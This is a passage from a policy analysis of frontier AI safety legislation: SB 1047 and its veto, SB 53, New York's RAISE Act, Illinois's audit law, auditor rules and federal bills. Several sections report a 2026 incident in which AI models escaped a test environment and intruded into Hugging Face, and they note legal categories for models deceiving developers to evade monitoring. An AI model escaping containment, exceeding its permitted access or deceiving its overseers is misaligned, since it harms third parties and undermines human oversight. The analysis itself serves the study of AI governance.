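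Some of the changes came from Anthropic, which had earlier offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the new version was halfway between the original and the one it had wanted. The company thought the benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The amendments did not win over the bill's opponents in Congress. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter on 19 August but still saw substantial problems in the bill's structure.

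### The votes

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Wiener's office gave slightly different figures on the day of each vote, 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The difference is probably because California's legislators can add or change votes afterward if the result stays the same. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had enough votes for an override in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly.

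### Whether "reasonable care" changed the law

Supporters presented the duty of care as modest because negligence law already requires companies to take reasonable care. Calvin called it the most common standard in existing liability law. Opponents thought the bill would hold developers responsible for crimes their users committed. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, argued in August 2024 that it would punish developers for misuse they could not predict.

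The supporters were right about the standard but understated what the bill added to it. In a negligence case, someone must already have been harmed, and the court must first decide whether the developer owed that person a duty of care, which is uncertain when a criminal directly caused the harm. SB 1047 would have established that duty for critical harm. It would also have let the Attorney General act before anyone was hurt. This was one of Anthropic's remaining worries, because an overeager official could misuse the power.

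The bill also would have required courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similar models. Anthropic liked this because a company could reduce its liability by writing a better protocol. None of these factors was conclusive, so a court could still have found the whole industry careless, as the judges did with tugboat owners in *The T. J. Hooper*.

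Two further provisions limited developers' ability to avoid liability. A developer could not use its terms of service to shift liability under the bill to its customers. And if affiliated companies had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably, and that structure would prevent the state from collecting, the court was to ignore the structure and hold all of them liable.

Li's objection still had some merit, because "reasonable" is vague when a field has few established practices. But the bill did not require developers to guarantee that nobody would misuse a model. Calvin explained that if a criminal could have done the same damage just as easily without the model, the developer would not have "materially enabled" the damage.

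### Open-weight models

The objection was stronger for companies that release open-weight models. In a letter to Wiener, Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, warned that liability for misuse would lead developers to stop releasing such models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She added that nobody would build a business on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

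Her fear of a kill switch does not fit the final text, which only required developers to be able to shut down copies of a model under their control. The requirement would not have applied to a copy that a start-up had downloaded and ran on its own computers. It did cover businesses that used a model through the developer's servers, but developers can usually cut off such customers anyway.

Her worry about releases was more serious. Before publishing a model, the developer had to consider what other people might turn it into, including versions with the safeguards removed. If a model could give real help with a biological weapon and anyone could strip out its safeguards cheaply, the developer probably could not have released it lawfully. The bill would have prevented open releases of the most dangerous models while allowing the rest. Supporters considered that the point of the bill. Others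 expected developers, unsure where the legal limit lay, to hold back harmless models too.

The bill's definition of a "derivative" was also loosely drafted. Read literally, it left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, and almost every attempt to remove a safeguard would fall below that amount. A court would probably have relied on other parts of the bill, which required developers to test for such changes, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model could not have been sure of that.

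Much of the opposition came from people who work on open models or invest in companies that use them. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which developed the open-weight Llama models, said regulating research and development would be disastrous for the field. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz complained that arbitrary and shifting thresholds would burden start-ups. The fixed dollar minimums in the final text addressed much of that complaint, since few start-ups spend $100 million training one model or $10 million adapting one.

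Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, had a different objection, that lawmakers should regulate applications instead of the underlying technology. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and its maker cannot make it safe for every use. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about phishing, and it has the same weakness when nobody outside the company is using the model.

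### Whether California should act

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August that it supported the bill's aim but that Congress should regulate instead. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise and classified information, and that competition among states for the few specialists would leave everyone with fewer. It also warned that differing state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal efforts.

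Eight members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, separately called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024). Wiener replied that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving California, because it would apply to anyone who offered services to Californians. He also said that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, since OpenAI had objected to giving state agencies responsibility for weapons risks, although in its letter it did not object to audits, protocols or shutdowns themselves.

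Anthropic agreed that these risks might in theory be a matter for the federal government, but it doubted that Congress would act in time. The bill still allowed Congress to act, since it would not apply where federal law preempted it.

Anthropic's doubt has proved justified so far. OpenAI's letter relied on President Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked five months later, and on bills in Congress that did not produce a comprehensive law. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's argument about expertise still deserves some weight. State officials would have needed federal help to judge whether a model could assist with a weapon, and the bill did not require federal agencies to provide it.

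### Whether the risks were real enough

Lofgren objected mainly that the science was too young. She argued that the bill relied on standards and tests nobody had written yet, and she saw little evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. She also said the bill largely ignored discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation, which were already hurting people.

Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the kinds of harm the bill covered, and that the question was whether AI would make it easier for them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, supported him. Hinton wanted legislation "with real teeth", and Bengio defended the bill in Fortune magazine. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign it. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo,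 said they were disappointed but not surprised by OpenAI's opposition to the bill, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*.

Expert support on both sides settled little, because the disagreement was about systems that did not exist yet. Anthropic did make a checkable forecast, that AI would have the potential for serious misuse, including in cyberattacks and biology, perhaps within one to three years. Twenty months later, its Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

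The forecast was about right for cybersecurity. But Lofgren had written about casualties, and no AI model is known to have caused mass casualties since then. The bill's supporters can reply that they wanted to prevent such an event, so its absence doesn't show they were wrong.

### The veto message

Newsom (2024) explained his decision in a three-page letter to the Senate. It contains four separate objections, and they have held up unevenly.

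Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security about the state's control of the technology.

Newsom had identified a real gap in the bill. Because of its $100 million minimum for training costs, a cheap model trained on virus genetics, for example, would have been exempt from the main duties however dangerous it was.

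So far, though, the most alarming capabilities have appeared first in very large models. The main model in the Hugging Face intrusion was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's largest models at the time, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, also uses a size threshold, so it does not cover small developers of specialized models either.

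The objection also has a logical problem, because the veto left small models unregulated just as the bill would have. If dangerous small models were the concern, the remedy was to add them to the bill.

Newsom wrote that the bill's standards did not depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He objected that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

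Under SB 1047, a developer had the same duties whether a customer used its covered model to summarize emails or to run a power station, because the bill regulated the model as a whole. It set no standards for summarizing emails. A model that can do both jobs needs testing once, and the developer cannot know in advance which customer will try to misuse it.

Later events are strong evidence against this objection. Fortune (2026) reported that the models that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, so a law based on how customers use a model would not have applied. SB 53 partly reaches beyond deployment by requiring large developers to give California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use (California Legislature).

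Newsom's first two objections seem to conflict. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Wiener complained that the governor thought the bill went both too far and not far enough. The two objections are consistent if the law should follow risk, covering a dangerous small model and sparing a harmless large one. But nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone tests it, so a law that requires testing has to select models by something else, such as size.

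Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He pointed to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was developing guidance, and to risk studies he had ordered from state agencies.

This was Newsom's most reasonable objection in 2024, when Anthropic also described the methods for reducing these risks as unsettled research. He followed it up by convening a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and SB 53 drew on their recommendations.

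Waiting for evidence is also risky. An analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature quoted an international report led by Bengio, which said that early rules may turn out to be useless, but that if capabilities jump suddenly, the evidence may arrive too late to help. SB 1047 would also have produced evidence. Developers would have kept test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, auditors would have reported on them, and the Attorney General would have received incident reports. The federal AI Safety Institute, which Newsom relied on for evidence, proved less dependable than he hoped because the Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and moved its focus away from safety.

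A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years. That looks right for audits, since California's would have started in 2026 and those in Illinois begin in 2028. The delay was shorter for published safety frameworks, because SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

Newsom wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and that the bill might curtail the innovation that made this possible. ThePrint reported that Meta had told Wiener the bill threatened to make the state unfavorable for AI. Lofgren noted that Meta had recently withheld some advanced models from Europe because of the rules there.

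Nobody can directly test whether SB 1047 would have driven AI developers out of California, because the bill never took effect. The nearest evidence is SB 53, which has not driven OpenAI or Anthropic out of San Francisco. But SB 53 has no bar on dangerous releases and no mandatory audits, so it is weak evidence of what a stricter law would have done. The Meta example shows that a company may keep a product out of a market to avoid its rules, but it is less clear that a developer would withdraw from the state where most of its engineers live.

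### What Newsom did not argue

Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom supported enforceable rules for AI companies. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, and said that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". He had just signed more than a dozen other bills on AI. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, since he thought California-only rules might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

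Newsom and Wiener both wanted binding rules but disagreed about their content, so the veto is poor evidence for relying on corporate structure. Still, it left developers with only their own policies to follow for another 15 months. On the day of the veto, Wiener said that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

In September 2026, Senator Scott Wiener joined lawmakers from New York and Illinois in asking the leading AI companies to agree on a slower pace of development, with outsiders checking that they kept to it. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, presents the agreement as a step companies could take immediately, in addition to new laws.

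### The Hugging Face intrusion under the bill's text

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July 2026 intrusion, which began in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI. He was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right. State officials had already decided that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Newsom's office responded that SB 53 was designed to be updated, and Lofgren said she did not regret opposing SB 1047.

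The models were probably large enough for SB 1047 to cover. OpenAI has not published their training costs, but training a frontier model in 2026 would very likely have taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

The bill's ban on dangerous use would probably not have stopped the test, because it exempted "reasonable evaluation" and OpenAI was evaluating the models. The Attorney General could have argued that it was unreasonable to test hacking skills with reduced safeguards behind a barrier the models could break. OpenAI would have replied that the test was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Even if the state had won that argument, it would have had to show an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

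The intrusion itself was not a critical harm. Breaking into another company's computers is the kind of act the bill's third category describes, since the models acted with little oversight and a person who did the same would be committing a crime. But nobody has reported casualties or damage close to $500 million. The state would have needed to argue from what might have happened, for instance if the models had got into a hospital's systems instead. That argument is plausible and a court might have accepted it, but the bill gave little guidance on how likely such an outcome had to be.

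Other duties did not depend on how much damage the models had done. OpenAI would have had to write and follow a protocol covering both the development and release of models. It would also have had to be able to shut down every copy it controlled. A shutdown might not have helped much in July, because Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to KQED.

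The duty to report incidents within 72 hours might have made more difference. An incident counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through, among other things, a model's unrequested autonomous behavior or a critical failure of the developer's controls. Both happened, and although it is debatable whether they increased the risk of a much larger harm, the case that they did is good because the models had just shown that they could escape a test and attack another company.

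A report on the intrusion itself would have told the state little that it did not soon learn from the news. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The earlier signs matter more. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The bill's 72-hour reporting period would have started once the company knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If the early warnings met that test, the Attorney General should have heard about them before the attack, although a company that overlooks a warning may also fail to report it.

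Employees who noticed the signs could have gone to the Attorney General, with protection against retaliation. An auditor would also have had wider access than the outside investigators OpenAI invited. Mission Local reports that those investigators could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to assess the company's internal controls in detail. However, the first annual audit might not have been finished by July 2026, and the state's binding rules for auditors were not due until January 2027.

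The bill allowed fines for harm below the "critical harm" threshold. If OpenAI had broken a duty, for example by departing from its own protocol when it set up the test, and this had led to theft or property damage at Hugging Face, the state could have sought up to 10% of the model's computing cost without proving $500 million of damage. But under the August amendments, a late report carried no fine unless the delay itself had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so the Attorney General could usually only have asked a court to order OpenAI to file it.

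## Laws that build on companies' own safety plans

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three experts what California should do instead. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill. Their final report appeared in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws on the same pattern. These laws let companies write their own safety frameworks but require them to publish and follow them. Illinois will also require companies to hire an outsider to check.

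Supporters of this arrangement want to keep the developer's expertise without depending on its goodwill. The engineers who know a model best choose the tests, and they can replace a test that no longer works without waiting for a legislature. But the company can no longer drop a promise quietly. Suppose its framework says that it will hold back any model that gives real help with a biological weapon until outside testers have approved the safeguards. If the framework is voluntary, the company can delete that promise if the tests go badly. Under SB 53 it can still delete it, but must publish the new version and give a reason. If it keeps the promise in the framework and releases the model anyway, the state can fine it.

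### From the expert report to SB 53

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, called their approach "trust but verify". They concluded from the history of consumer products and energy policy that a government can build on an industry's expertise if it also has reliable ways to verify what companies claim. They found that AI developers had not yet agreed on what to disclose. They took no position on any bill, but their recommendations included public reporting, protection for whistleblowers, evaluations by outsiders and a system for reporting accidents.

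Newsom wanted regulation to be based on evidence, and the report also argued that this evidence should include simulations, tests and the experience of other industries, as well as harm that has already happened. Since the science of testing AI was immature, it recommended laws that would produce better information.

SB 53 cites the report in its opening findings and adopts most of these ideas. The main omission is outside evaluation, which the law encourages but does not require, so most verification remains voluntary.

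### What SB 53 requires

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. The framework must explain how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does then, and how it reviews those steps before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. It must also describe how the company protects unreleased models from theft, responds to incidents, and makes sure that staff follow the framework. The remaining subjects are how the company uses outside assessors and recognized standards, when it updates the framework, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

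The law requires only that a company describe its approach to each subject, and sets no minimum. A company could probably comply by writing that it consults outside assessors "where appropriate".

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company could therefore weaken its framework, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The statute does not settle whether the old or the new text binds the company in the meantime.

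A second document, the transparency report, is due by the time a developer releases a new model. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. A company that already publishes a "system card", the technical report that usually accompanies a new model, can include all this information in it.

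A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for models used only inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's records law.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This rule also covers statements outside the company's safety framework, so it would presumably apply to an executive who falsely told an interviewer that the company had finished its safety tests.

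Developers must report only four kinds of incident. Three require harm: theft of a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The fourth, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. These limits explain how California officials could decide that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, but if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

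Employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents can report serious dangers to the Attorney General or federal authorities, and the company may not punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

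Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and show the reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for reports that accuse them. This helps with a weakness of Anthropic's structure, where several managers could soften a warning before it reached the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The law makes the corporate structure work better, because a cautious board can use its powers only if it hears about the danger.

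Under SB 53, fines apply only to large developers, and the maximum fine per violation amounts to at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to report them.

### Whether companies will promise less

A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to make vague ones. A lawyer reviewing a safety framework will prefer "we will consider delaying deployment" to "we will not deploy", because it is hard to prove that a company failed to consider something. The public might then get promises that companies are more likely to keep but that require less of them.

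Publishing the framework puts some pressure on a company to keep it strong, because customers, recruits and journalists can compare it with a rival's, and the company has to explain any weakening. Lawmakers could also prevent weak frameworks by setting minimum content, such as a list of capabilities that every developer must test for. But each item they add replaces some of the developer's judgment with the lawmakers', and the case for this kind of law depends on leaving most of that judgment to the developer.

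### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she wrote that the original "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

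New York's amended RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also copied a weakness, since loss of control still counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

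New York's main addition is a new office to oversee the law, housed in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can issue rules to implement the law, so it could make vague duties more precise without another vote in the legislature. That power probably does not allow it to add a ban on dangerous releases.

New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The bill as first passed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul's office announced that these limits would fall to $1 million and $3 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

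### Illinois and the independent audit

The Illinois law, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 with AI companies' backing, Governing reported. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law generally follows the California and New York laws but adds an annual independent audit. The paper describes New York's law as covering only harm to at least 100 people and models that cost over $100 million to train, but these figures probably come from the text before the March amendments.

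From 2028, each large developer will have to hire an auditor with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor will check whether the company has complied with the act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. The auditor's report must explain every failure to comply and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. A company that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

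Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. That improves on SB 53, under which the state depends largely on the company's own account. But the company still decides what its processes are intended to do, so an auditor who finds that it followed a weak framework will have to report that it complied, even if the model is dangerous.

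A bad report does not stop a release either, though the Attorney General can sue for a fine, and customers can read the published version and decide whether to stay. Because the audit is annual and a developer may release several models in a year, the auditor will often examine decisions the company can no longer reverse.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. To counter this, Illinois requires auditors to be independent and competent, but in 2026 few organizations had both the skill to examine a frontier developer and no financial ties to one.

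### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that may help to create such organizations. Neither makes a developer submit to an audit.

SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors the state recognizes as competent to judge an AI system's risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An organization may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also have procedures for suspending or removing an organization because of conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards.

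The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering, and anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as it is finished.

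Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". She added that safety audits work best against a defined standard. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction, though it would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationally.

Illinois will require developers to commission audits from January 2028. California is due to finish its criteria for recognizing good auditors only that month, and its register will not become compulsory until a year later. Developers will probably have to choose their first Illinois auditors without much help from either California law.

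The table compares the state laws. In its second column, the fines are those Hochul's office announced.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same companies | Much the same companies | AI auditors |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models | The same | The same, plus a yearly audit | Show competence and independence; register from 2029 |
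| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | No such duty |
| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Independent auditor; emergency management agency; Attorney General | Government Operations Agency |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Loss of recognition or registration |
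| Power to block a dangerous model | None | None | None | None |
| Preemption | Overrides local rules made since 2025; yields to federal law | Yields to federal law | Yields to federal law | Yields to federal law |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | January 2027, with later deadlines |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills had failed to gain support, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This could reflect agreement on sensible rules or show that the rules demand little. According to the text of SB 53, the major developers were already writing and publishing safety frameworks, so the law's main effect on them is to make it harder to stop doing so. The Illinois audit requirement gives them a new obligation.

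### Regulating the company instead of the model

All three state laws still define frontier developers by the computation used to train their models, and efficiency gains make such thresholds outdated. In theory, a law could instead define them by characteristics of the company, such as its spending on AI research. Anthropic's June proposal used both approaches, combining a compute threshold with a test of revenue or research spending.

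The entity-based rule that Ball prefers would cover a developer's research practices, its security, and its models, both those it sold and those it only used internally. Regulators could also look at issues that aren't specific to one model, such as whether a company lets its systems run experiments unattended or how many people can copy its most valuable files.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows the appeal of such laws. It arose from how OpenAI ran a test, and a rule about the company's testing practices would have applied no matter which models were involved.

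An entity-based rule would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, which was one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047. A large company might also move its riskiest research into a smaller one. SB 53 guards against this by counting the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), but a start-up that only rents computers from a larger partner may not be an affiliate. For a company like Google, which does much besides AI, lawmakers would have to specify which parts of the business the rule covers. These problems seem manageable if the aim is to supervise the few companies at the frontier, but someone would still have to watch for dangerous models elsewhere.

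### Private overseers and protection from lawsuits

Ball also proposed in 2025 that private bodies, rather than a government agency, should supervise developers. A government commission would license several of these bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, meet its standards and accept a yearly audit. In return, the developer could not be sued for harm caused by people who misused its models.

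A developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so someone harmed by a model that escaped from a test could still sue. Lawmakers could narrow it further, for example to incidents with less than $500 million of property damage.

Ball compares AI with electricity. A power company can be liable if its badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody expects it to pay for a fraud committed on a computer it powers. He thinks that making developers liable for every misuse of a general-purpose intelligence would leave them answerable for almost anything people do. He also considers lawsuits wasteful, since only about half the money awarded reaches the victims. The comparison is weaker for the dangers that worry most supporters of regulation, because an AI developer can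 often train a model to refuse help with a weapon, while a power company cannot tell whether a customer is using its electricity for fraud.

Competition among overseers should keep costs down and encourage better methods of inspection, but it could also make them lenient. If a private overseer has four clients of equal size, losing one costs it a quarter of its income, and each client can threaten to switch to a less demanding overseer.

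Ball's main safeguard is collective punishment. If an overseer ignores a client's violations, the commission can revoke the overseer's licence, and all of the overseer's clients lose their protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would therefore avoid an overseer known to be lax. Ball also suggests making overseers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off overseers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

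Whether the main safeguard would work depends on how long a developer would go without protection after losing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that protection is worth $100 million a year to a developer and that a strict overseer costs it $30 million a year more than a lenient one. Choosing the lenient one adds a 10% chance each year of losing protection because of another client's misconduct. If getting a new certificate takes a year, the expected cost of that risk is $10 million, so the lenient overseer is still cheaper. If it takes four years, the expected cost is $40 million, and the strict one is cheaper. The commission would therefore have to stop developers from moving straight to another overseer. It might hesitate to do that, or to revoke the overseer's licence, if doing so would expose half the industry to lawsuits at once.

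A more basic problem is that protection from lawsuits is valuable only if lawsuits are a serious threat, and for the reasons Shavell gave, they are a weak threat in the case of the worst disasters. A developer that expects to escape liability anyway has little reason to opt in. Ball's plan should therefore work better for moderate, traceable harms than for catastrophes.

SB 813 began as something close to this plan. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified, and the Attorney General would choose the bodies. In a later version, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, a new state commission would designate them. The law Newsom signed has neither the commission nor the immunity. A court may consider that a company passed a recognized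 audit, but that does not decide the case. Developers therefore have less reason to volunteer for audits, and people harmed by AI keep their right to sue.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, offered developers much easier terms than Ball's proposal, which would at least make them satisfy an overseer first. Introduced in February 2026, the bill would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). A careless developer could therefore have kept its protection by publishing those two documents.

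### The bills in Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act is the federal bill closest to the state laws, because it also relies on reports and audits. But it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, a power with no equivalent in the laws in the table. A developer could follow its framework and still have to withdraw a model. This power addresses the main weakness of laws based on company plans, but critics of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic would fear it.

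The ban on uncontrollable AI proposed by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would apply regardless of what safeguards a developer promised. To determine which models the ban covers, someone would have to test them, probably with the developer's help, and decide how much evidence of control is enough. The bill would change what happens after a worrying result, but officials would still need reliable information from inside the companies.

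Safety advocates complain that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. No official has a dedicated power to block such a model, but a federal law can still take away existing options. It could displace stricter state laws, or set conditions for government action where a state's Attorney General can now seek a court order under general law. A law that creates a narrow new power might therefore leave officials less able to act than before.

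Anthropic replied that it would revise the draft, and the proposals Amodei published in November go well beyond what the critics thought the draft would achieve. The promise to revise is reasonable, but the wording matters more, because a power to block models is of little use if the government must first prove something that only the developer's records could show.

### Preemption

Congress can displace state AI laws by setting either a floor, which leaves states free to demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. Developers generally want a ceiling, because a floor would still leave them with several sets of rules. California's SB 53 similarly overrides rules on catastrophic risk that cities and counties in the state have adopted since January 2025. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

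In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump warned that 50 different regimes would burden start-ups in particular, according to the UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. An order cannot repeal state statutes, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to remove them.

The warning fits AI legislation as a whole better than it fits the frontier laws. State legislatures were considering more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, which opposes many of them, argues that there are several patchworks, on subjects such as pricing algorithms as well as frontier models. It also points out that states copy one another's mistakes. After California required large platforms to label AI-generated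 content, Newsom asked the legislature to fix the law before it took effect, but the idea had already spread to New York, Florida and Virginia.

The frontier laws, by contrast, are similar enough for a company to follow all three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models across the country. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. A company could take 15 days in California while meeting the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois, but it would gain little from the extra time. Most start-ups fall below the revenue threshold for the heavier duties.

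A federal ceiling would therefore save frontier developers less than talk of 50 regimes suggests. The effect on the public would depend on which federal law replaced the state ones. Replacing them with the FRONTIER Act's audits and power to suspend models could be a net gain for safety. A disclosure law with the same preemption would remove Illinois's audit requirement without adding a comparable safeguard.

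None of the federal proposals had become law by late November 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A broad preemption law passed in 2027 could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one is due.

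## How corporate structures have held up under pressure

The state laws on frontier AI can punish a developer for breaking its own rules, but none gives an official a dedicated power to block a release. The decision to release a model still belongs mainly to the company's directors. OpenAI, DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have all tried or proposed legal structures that would free those directors from the pursuit of profit. OpenAI's history is the most useful because its board used its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, but he was soon reinstated.

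### OpenAI's nonprofit and the cap on returns

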